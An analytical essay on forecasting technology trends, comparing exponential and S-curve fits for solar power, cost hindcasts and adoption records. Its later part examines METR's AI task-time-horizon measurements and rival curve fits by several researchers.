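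Solar power is the standard example of forecasters predicting a slowdown too early. Alexander ranks it second in his list of such mistakes, citing A. E. Hoekstra's comparison of actual growth with successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The outlooks repeatedly showed new installations levelling off or even declining, but installations kept increasing. Some of these outlooks are scenarios that assume particular policies, so a low figure is not always a failed forecast, but the figures have been too low for a long time. Wagenvoort compares solar output in 2024, about 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours), with the 1,837 scenarios in the last report of the UN's climate panel. The typical scenario has 7.7 PWh in 2050, which implies growth of less than 6 per cent a year, compared with recent growth of roughly 30 per cent.

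Extending the exponential did not work well either. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) contrasted an optimistic IEA scenario, in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extrapolation of past growth, in which solar supplies 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. Solar supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024, or 6 per cent of the world's electricity, and at its recent growth rate it would pass 16 per cent before 2030, so the IEA scenario now looks about twenty years too late. But 1.9 PWh is only a little over 2 per cent of the world's useful energy consumption of about 80 PWh. Three more years of 30 per cent growth would bring solar's share to 5 per cent, about a quarter of what the extrapolation gave for 2027.

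### Choosing among growth curves

A single case can illustrate almost any lesson, so several researchers have tested forecasting methods on many records at once. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam used 25 records of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted 17 growth curves to 20 years of each record and compared the forecasts with the last 10 or 11 years. Two versions of the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve did significantly better than more elaborate models. Those models included FLOG, a flexible logistic curve whose added flexibility made its forecasts worse. Bewley and Fiebig designed it in 1988 to widen the use of the logistic equation, according to *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026).

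In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam extended the list to 29 curves and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. In their simulations, identifying the right class was easier than identifying the best curve, so they combined the forecasts of several curves. The combined forecast tended to do better than the individual forecasts.

Combining forecasts protects well against choosing the wrong S-curve, but an average of S-curves still has a ceiling. Combining doesn't help if the growth isn't S-shaped or if the ceiling moves, as it did for the American population. Telephone ownership was also a favourable test of combining forecasts, because its upper limit was known.

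### Hindcasts of cost

The largest hindcasts concern cost. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six proposed laws of progress to the data up to each year and compared the forecasts with later costs. The most relevant here are a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production. In Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so every doubling of the total ever made reduces cost by the same percentage.

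Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A third proposal, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

There is a simple reason for the near tie. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production x grows as e^(gt). Time is then proportional to ln x, and substituting it into the cost formula gives

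cost ∝ x^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.3, for example, each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by 21 per cent. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all the records of Nagy and colleagues, so the laws made nearly the same forecasts. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that their errors were highly correlated. It points out that a hindcast with Wright's law uses the actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The small advantage of Wright's law is therefore worth less in practice.

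The laws would disagree if production stopped growing. Cumulative production would still increase, but by a smaller percentage every year, so Wright's law would predict that costs fall more and more slowly. Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate. The database contains too few cases of declining production to test this well.

Forecast errors increased steadily with the horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale and found that their square root grew linearly, at a typical rate of 2.5 per cent a year. As a rough illustration, they used data up to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is thus a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

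Farmer and Lafond replaced the fitted trend line with a random walk. If y is the logarithm of cost, their model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and not from an old trend line. It extends that cost at the average rate of the last m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error after τ years, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

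(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate. The factor in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks. With five years of history and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives 60. The square root of that is 7.7, so the typical error is almost eight times the size of an ordinary yearly shock. With sixteen years of history, it is 4.3 times the size.

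Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by similar years. Allowing for this brought the model into agreement with the data. Longer histories improved the forecasts, up to the maximum of 16 years for which enough data existed. Older data would have made the forecasts worse if rates of progress often changed permanently.

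The one sign of a slowdown in these results is that costs fell slightly less than forecast at long horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily be chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real bias, though it comes from fewer technologies. Gradual levelling off would produce this pattern, but the effect is small compared with the ordinary error of such forecasts.

For solar modules, the model predicts a price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, down from $0.82 in 2013 (in 2013 dollars). The forecast's standard deviation is a factor of 1.6 after 5 years, 2.1 after 10 and 2.8 after 17. The model therefore gives a 5 per cent chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, and across the 53 technologies the standard deviation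 of the yearly shocks was about three-quarters of the rate of improvement, plus a small constant.

### The shape of 120 adoption records

For adoption, the largest study is Wagenvoort's. He and his co-authors collected 1,362 records, from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones, and narrowed them down to 120 technologies that had reached at least 80 per cent of their estimated ceilings. The curve that described them best was a Richards curve:

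dx/dt = r · x · (1 − (x/K)^β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. The records favour a β of about 2/3, which puts the inflection point at 46 per cent of the ceiling instead of 50. That sounds like a small change, but it makes growth slow down noticeably earlier:

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate left, logistic | Growth rate left, β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% |
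| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |

If adoption usually follows the curve in the right-hand column, early data contain somewhat more information about the ceiling than the logistic calculations suggest. A technology whose growth rate has fallen by a fifth from its initial value would be at 20 per cent of its ceiling on a logistic curve, but at only 9 per cent on this one. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve would therefore estimate the ceiling at less than half its true level.

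After Wagenvoort rescaled all the records to the same height, starting growth rate and date, this one curve explained 93 per cent of the variance. He then used Bayesian methods to hindcast the records. Once a technology had reached 5 per cent of its eventual ceiling, the median error was less than a factor of two, even for forecasts decades ahead. The new curve had smaller errors than the logistic at every horizon. The Gompertz curve was slightly better at short horizons, but its long-range forecasts were much too low.

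These results are far better than those of simple curve fitting at the same stage in Wagenvoort's simulations. The improvement comes partly from the prior, which incorporates the growth rates of other technologies. But Wagenvoort chose β, and the parameter for how long shocks persist, using the complete records of the same 120 technologies, so the hindcasts are not fully independent. The forecasts were also too confident about high outcomes, and he had to widen them. A less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results.

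The best-fitting curve has also changed during the project. In a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Farmer described an earlier version with 47 technologies, in which the Gompertz curve explained more than half the variance at the point of fastest growth. Wagenvoort suggests that the Gompertz curve may seem to fit well because averaging many logistic curves with different speeds and dates produces something like a Gompertz curve, even though none of the individual technologies follows one.

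The method estimates that solar power is now at between 0.3 and 14 per cent of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2 per cent. The thesis forecasts solar output of 13 to 470 PWh a year in 2050, with a median of about 80. The August 2026 version by Wagenvoort and colleagues narrows this to between 18 and 290 PWh, with a median of about 85. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 16, and its upper end is several times the useful energy that the world consumes today. The method uses only data on past growth, so it can't account for whether there will be demand for this much electricity.

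### Adoption and performance

Adoption and performance level off for different reasons. Adoption slows as the technology reaches most of the people who could take it up. When most people own a mobile phone, few are left to buy their first, and once railways connect the main cities, the remaining routes are less profitable. This is close to the mechanism behind the logistic equation, and it often allows an independent estimate of the ceiling. Physics and money limit performance and cost, and a different technology can often get around a physical limit.

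The hindcasts support this distinction, though not very strongly. Costs stayed close to exponential trends for up to 20 years, with only the slight slowdown at long horizons. Farmer and Lafond say that in their exploratory work, production seemed more likely than cost to deviate systematically from an exponential. In solar power, the number of panels measures adoption and the price per watt measures performance. Similarly, in the accounting identity for AI compute, the number of chips depends on how many are produced and bought, while peak speed and algorithmic efficiency measure performance.

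The maximum number of users may not be a good estimate of a technology's ceiling, because intensity of use also varies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that developing economies use them only 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The average delay before a new technology reaches a country has fallen from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. According to *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, technologies spread faster when they are newer, smaller, simpler and more standardised, need less material and have shorter lives. The growth rate of phones is therefore a poor guide to how fast power stations will spread.

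Limits on performance often come from a component that doesn't improve. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal-fired electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend, and fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of the electricity. Even if power stations cost nothing to build and run, the cost of coal power at present efficiency could not fall below 40 per cent of its current level. Typical plants turn about a third of the heat into electricity. Doubling their efficiency would halve the fuel bill, but the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

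Sales of a technology pay for its next improvement, so adoption affects performance. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Chips can then follow Moore's law only while the market grows enough to pay for the factories. If adoption levels off, performance may level off too, as Wright's law would also predict.

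### How successive S-curves produce an exponential

*The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a superposition of S-curves, one for each new technology. The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose a new technology arrives every 10 years, each with 10 times the ceiling of the last. Each follows a logistic curve that initially doubles every year, and the record measures their total:

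total = Σ Kₙ / (1 + e^(−r(t − tₙ))), with Kₙ₊₁ = 10 · Kₙ and tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + 10 years

Each technology in the sum repeats the growth curve of the one before it, 10 years later and at 10 times the size, so the total grows exactly tenfold every decade. The total stays within about 22 per cent of an exponential trend that doubles every 3.0 years, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yet each technology levels off within several years of its inflection point.

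Yearly growth is much less regular, varying between about 12 and 43 per cent around an average of 26. A forecaster with five or six years of data could see a clear bend, fit an S-curve to it and be right about the current technology. The forecast for the total would still fail as soon as the next technology started growing rapidly.

The result depends on two assumptions, that successors keep arriving at regular intervals and that each multiplies the ceiling by the same factor. If each one added the same amount instead, the total would grow linearly, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. If no successor arrives, the total stops at the last ceiling, as the airspeed record did. Successive S-curves explain how exponential growth can continue after each technology levels off, but they give no reason to expect another successor.

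The idea is also easy to apply too freely, since enough S-curves can reproduce almost any rising record after the fact. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the development of AI as a series of logistic waves. Such a model makes a risky prediction only if it specifies in advance when the next wave will begin and how high it will go. The ceiling of each wave is as hard to estimate as that of a single curve, and forecasters must also estimate the size of waves that have not started.

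### Which trends get into the record

Well-known exponential trends such as Moore's law are a misleading sample because they became famous by lasting. A trend that ends after six years seldom gets a name. Suppose 1,000 trends begin together and each has a 5 per cent chance of ending in any given year. After 40 years about 129 are left, and each still has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the following year. Their median remaining life is 13.5 years, rather than the 40 that Lindy's law would suggest. A long record is evidence that a trend will outlast newer ones only if some trends are inherently more durable than others, because the fragile ones then drop out early.

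Lists of failed forecasts do not show how often people make each kind of mistake. Alexander lists slowdowns that people predicted too early, but a similar list of exponentials that people extended too far could include clock speed and the projection of 20 per cent solar energy by 2027.

Hindcasts of whole databases are better because they include forecasts from before a trend broke, but researchers still choose what goes into the database. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data were available, provided a record had at least 10 years without gaps. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. The hindcasts therefore measure forecast accuracy only for technologies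 that did improve.

The remaining 53 technologies are also not very varied, since 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so it ends a year before the first oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Longer records also produce far more forecasts, and American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391. Farmer and Lafond found that their main results did not change when they gave every technology equal weight or dropped a random half of them, but neither check can make up for the missing chemical data after 1972.

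Wagenvoort's selection has the opposite effect. He kept only technologies that were close to their estimated ceilings, so every record in his set levels off. Because the set leaves out technologies that failed early or are still growing exponentially, it can show what shape adoption takes when it ends in a plateau, but not how many technologies reach one. Even a record that seems complete may not be. In 1950 the American population was at 82 per cent of the ceiling that Pearl and colleagues had estimated in 1940, which would have been enough to count as mature.

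## Rival curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can do

In AI, the dispute between exponentials and S-curves is mostly about the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. A time horizon has no upper limit, whereas most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot exceed 100, so their scores must level off even if the systems keep improving.

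### How METR scores a model

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

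For each model separately, METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50 per cent horizon of just under 12 hours and a slope of roughly 0.6, so its 80 per cent horizon is a little over an hour.

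A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The scoring curve is a logistic that relates a model's success rate to task length, with a ceiling of 100 per cent. It would have the same shape whether AI progress was speeding up or had stopped. The forecasts depend on a different curve, fitted to the horizons of successive models plotted against their release dates.

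### METR's exponential

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted an exponential to the logarithms of the horizons of leading models and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The fit was much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated the trend after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228:

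| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new-suite figure for 2019 still uses old scores for the three earliest models. In the other two rows, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The new suite reduced the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected recent models most. The correction reduced their horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

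METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to the trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and considers ceilings estimated from early data too unstable.

### A logistic curve through the same horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one anyway. Their paper appeared in February 2026 and later became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

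h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. METR's original paper had claimed that a logistic would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

They also report a mean squared error of 27 square minutes for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize this error, while METR chose its curve to minimize the error in the logarithm of task length.

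A mean squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, which is 3 per cent of the newest model's 173-minute horizon but nearly all of GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. A single miss of 71 minutes on the newest model would produce the exponential's error of 340, averaged over 15 models, even if the curve fitted the other 14 perfectly. The comparison is therefore a very weak test of how well the curves fit the years when horizons were a few minutes or less.

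Ge and colleagues do not state their ceiling, but it can be estimated from their inflection date. On METR's old suite, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, lies between these dates. Half the ceiling is therefore roughly 100 minutes, and the full ceiling is a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

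A curve that has this ceiling and inflection date and also passes close to the 173 minutes of November 2025 gives less than half a minute for GPT-4, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve's value is too low by a factor of more than ten, which is a large error on a logarithmic scale but a small one in raw minutes.

### Two S-curves multiplied

Ge and colleagues put more weight on an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential until now. In their account, the abilities of basic language models grew quickly as developers added data and parameters, then began to level off. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason, that is, to write out intermediate steps before answering, and this took over as the source of growth. Their product model is

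h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is a logistic curve for the base model and r is a logistic curve for reasoning, which counts as zero in models without it. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

The paper includes a theorem about a simplified case. Take k logistic curves with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 1, with inflection points at α, 2α, … kα, and multiply them:

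f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and α ≥ 2

Then:

- For x ≤ 0, f(x) lies between one fifth of e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) and the whole of it, which is exponential growth at rate k.
- For x between jα and (j + 1)α, with j from 0 to k − 1, f(x) lies between e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) / 20 and e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2).
- For x ≥ kα, f(x) lies between 1/4 and 1, so growth is over.

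The middle case is easier to understand from growth rates, which add up when factors multiply. With three curves spaced 4 units apart, the total growth rate starts at 3. It is 2 halfway between the first and second inflection points, 1 halfway between the second and third, and close to 0 well after the last. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, and on a logarithmic scale the curve bends downwards long before the final inflection point, but Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that continues to that point with a shrinking base.

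Growth in METR's record has sped up since 2024, if its rate has changed at all. The product model can reproduce this because its reasoning term starts from zero when the first reasoning model arrives. The simplified theorem doesn't allow for such a start, so it shows that a product of S-curves with ceilings must eventually level off, but it doesn't explain the recent growth.

The errors reported for the product model don't help much in choosing a shape either. Ge and colleagues report errors of 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential ones, and they take the difference as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But the exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case (with γ₂ set to zero), and that curve had an error of 340. The error is much higher for the exponential product model because they fitted the product models to individual passes and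 failures but measured their error in squared minutes.

### How the forecasts fared

Critics quickly declared the paper refuted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks it first among premature predictions of a slowdown, ahead of the solar forecasts.

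METR did not add measured horizons for the new models until 20 February. In December 2025, however, before the paper came out, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, well above the implied ceiling of about 200. This estimate used the old suite, so no change of tasks complicated the comparison. But its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

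Claude Opus 4.6 made the case much stronger. Its 12-hour horizon was measured on the new suite, where the recent models that METR re-tested had horizons 7 to 55 per cent longer than before. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it between 3.5 and 5.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, almost all of it above that range. When METR left out every task with a public description, in case the model had seen some in training, the horizon was still 7 hours 11 minutes.

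The product model did better but was also too low. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025, it would have been about 6.4 hours in early July 2026, when the model's forecast begins to level off. Opus 4.6 had passed that in February. By the same reasoning, METR's seven-month exponential was too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the old trend to give slightly less than 20 hours at the end of 2026 and chose 24 hours as her median forecast. Within weeks she considered that forecast much too conservative.

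These results count against a ceiling of a few hours, but a logistic with a ceiling of 500 hours would easily have passed the same test. Ge and colleagues claimed less than their critics suggest. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. They also warned that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that multiplying the components was an unproven assumption, and that two components were too few. They thought a breakthrough as large as reasoning would extend the growth, but the data cannot show whether to expect one.

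### Four paths that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion with a better method. METR first scores each model and then draws a line through the scores. Moss did both at once with item response theory, a statistical method for school exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here, the candidates are AI models and the questions are tasks. METR's scoring curve does not explicitly allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

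He then had ability follow one of four paths over time. A straight line means exponential growth of the time horizon, because ability is on a logarithmic scale of task length. A quadratic curve makes growth speed up, and a power law can make it speed up or slow down. The fourth path is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted METR's new-suite data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50 per cent horizon of a month or of 125 years:

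| Path of ability | One month of human work (95% interval) | 125 years of human work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
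| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.1). Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human completion times as exact. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed his prior for that date.

The near tie is unsurprising because Moss scores the fits by how well they predict each result from all the others. A model's results on the remaining tasks already make its ability fairly clear, so the shape of the trend makes little difference to the prediction. The score is therefore a weak test of a forecast for 2028.

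Someone from METR objected that the data go back to 2019 and that the S-curve and the quadratic would probably fit the older models badly. Moss refitted all four paths with those models included, and the scores were even closer together. He also thinks METR overstates the 80 per cent horizons by a factor of about ten, but a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found them to be about twice as long as METR's figures. In Moss's tables, the choice between his two definitions of 80 per cent success moves the forecast dates by 10 to 20 months, much less than the choice between an S-curve and any of the other three paths.

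### What a tenfold longer task means

A straight line on a logarithmic scale treats going from 3 minutes to 30 the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether both increases add equally to a task's difficulty for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve rises fairly steadily for most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

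A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore not much harder for AI than one that takes 3. A slight improvement can increase a model's horizon tenfold over this range, while the next tenfold increase requires far more progress. On all twelve of their measures, their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era.

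Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the result, it almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's line therefore seems to show a steady rise in ability at this set of tasks, even where its values in minutes are questionable.

Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it rises faster, the horizon's growth rate will fall even if ability grows as steadily as before, and a fitted S-curve will show a ceiling. If difficulty instead levels off again over some range of lengths, the horizon's growth will seem to accelerate suddenly.

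### A test for acceleration

Other measures of capability can show whether the faster growth since 2024 is peculiar to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts and no external tools

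Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, compared their forecasts with actual results up to six months later, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This hindcast is a much stricter test than the fits of Ge and colleagues.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, although that record includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

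None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test did not include an S-curve and could not have favoured one. It could have detected a slowdown, because two of the curves can bend downwards at a break.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning models caused the recent surge, but Epoch AI represents it as a new, steeper line, while Ge and colleagues represent it as an S-curve that was approaching its inflection point. *METR Time Horizons* partly supports Ge and colleagues. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer can increase spending on one kind of training tenfold in a year if that training starts at 1 per cent of the budget, but not if it starts at 50 per cent.

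Later evidence so far favours further acceleration, at least at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, based on internal data from Anthropic. By Anthropic's index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called that figure very uncertain.

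Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

### When models outgrow the tests

All these arguments depend on the horizons of the newest models, which are the hardest to measure reliably. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. If all 31 took exactly 12 hours, and a model's success fell off with the slope of 0.6 given above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 17 on average, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 20. Chance would typically change either number by about 3. A doubling of the horizon, which METR's exponential predicts every three to seven months, would therefore be barely detectable.

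A strong model's estimated horizon also depends on its results on very easy tasks. METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Although this could only improve the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Other reasonable scoring curves reduce the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent.

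When the best models can complete nearly every task in a suite, errors in the recorded task times inflate the newest horizons, which can hide a slowdown. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks recorded as longest, and only the strongest models get credit for completing those. METR estimates that correcting for this might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. If progress did slow, an overestimate of that size could keep the latest horizon on the earlier trend for a few months.

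The suite can also hide a speed-up. Its longest tasks take no more than 30 hours, so it can't measure whether a model could do a month's work. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If several later models were all labelled "above 16 hours", the record would look like the top of an S-curve even if their abilities were growing faster than ever.

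METR responded with new tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The results were much weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

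Performance on real work is another check on the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these four percentages into METR's scoring formula, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October. The doubling time is five months, close to METR's, but both horizons are far below 12 hours.

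The 80 per cent horizon from the same calculation hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the scoring curve becomes less steep. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. But it agrees with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's real tasks have lengthened far more slowly since June than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Someone could use OpenAI's figures to argue for steady exponential growth or for near stagnation, depending on which success rate they consider important.

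### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Lindy's law, which Alexander uses by default for poorly understood trends, requires no curve fitting. Under this law, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting another s years. Alexander uses T = 7 for the growth in AI, which gives a 22 per cent (1 − 7/9) chance that it ends within two years.

The formula also follows from an assumption about the trend itself. Suppose it has a constant but unknown rate λ of ending, and that before seeing any data one considers all values of λ equally likely. The chance of surviving T years is e^(−λT). Averaging over λ, the chance of surviving s more years, given that the trend has survived T, is

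∫ e^(−λ(T+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + s)

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The assumption of equally likely values carries a lot of weight here. Anyone who knew how long similar trends had lasted would use that information instead and get a different percentage.

Alexander says that he assumed a Pareto distribution and admits that he does not know what this would mean for AI. There are many Pareto distributions, and for a trend that has already lasted T years they give the chance of surviving s more as

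(T/(T + s))^a

The 22 per cent figure is correct only if a = 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. But Alexander's rule is that a process will on average continue about as long as it already has. The average remaining life is T/(a − 1), which equals T only if a = 2. In that case, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.

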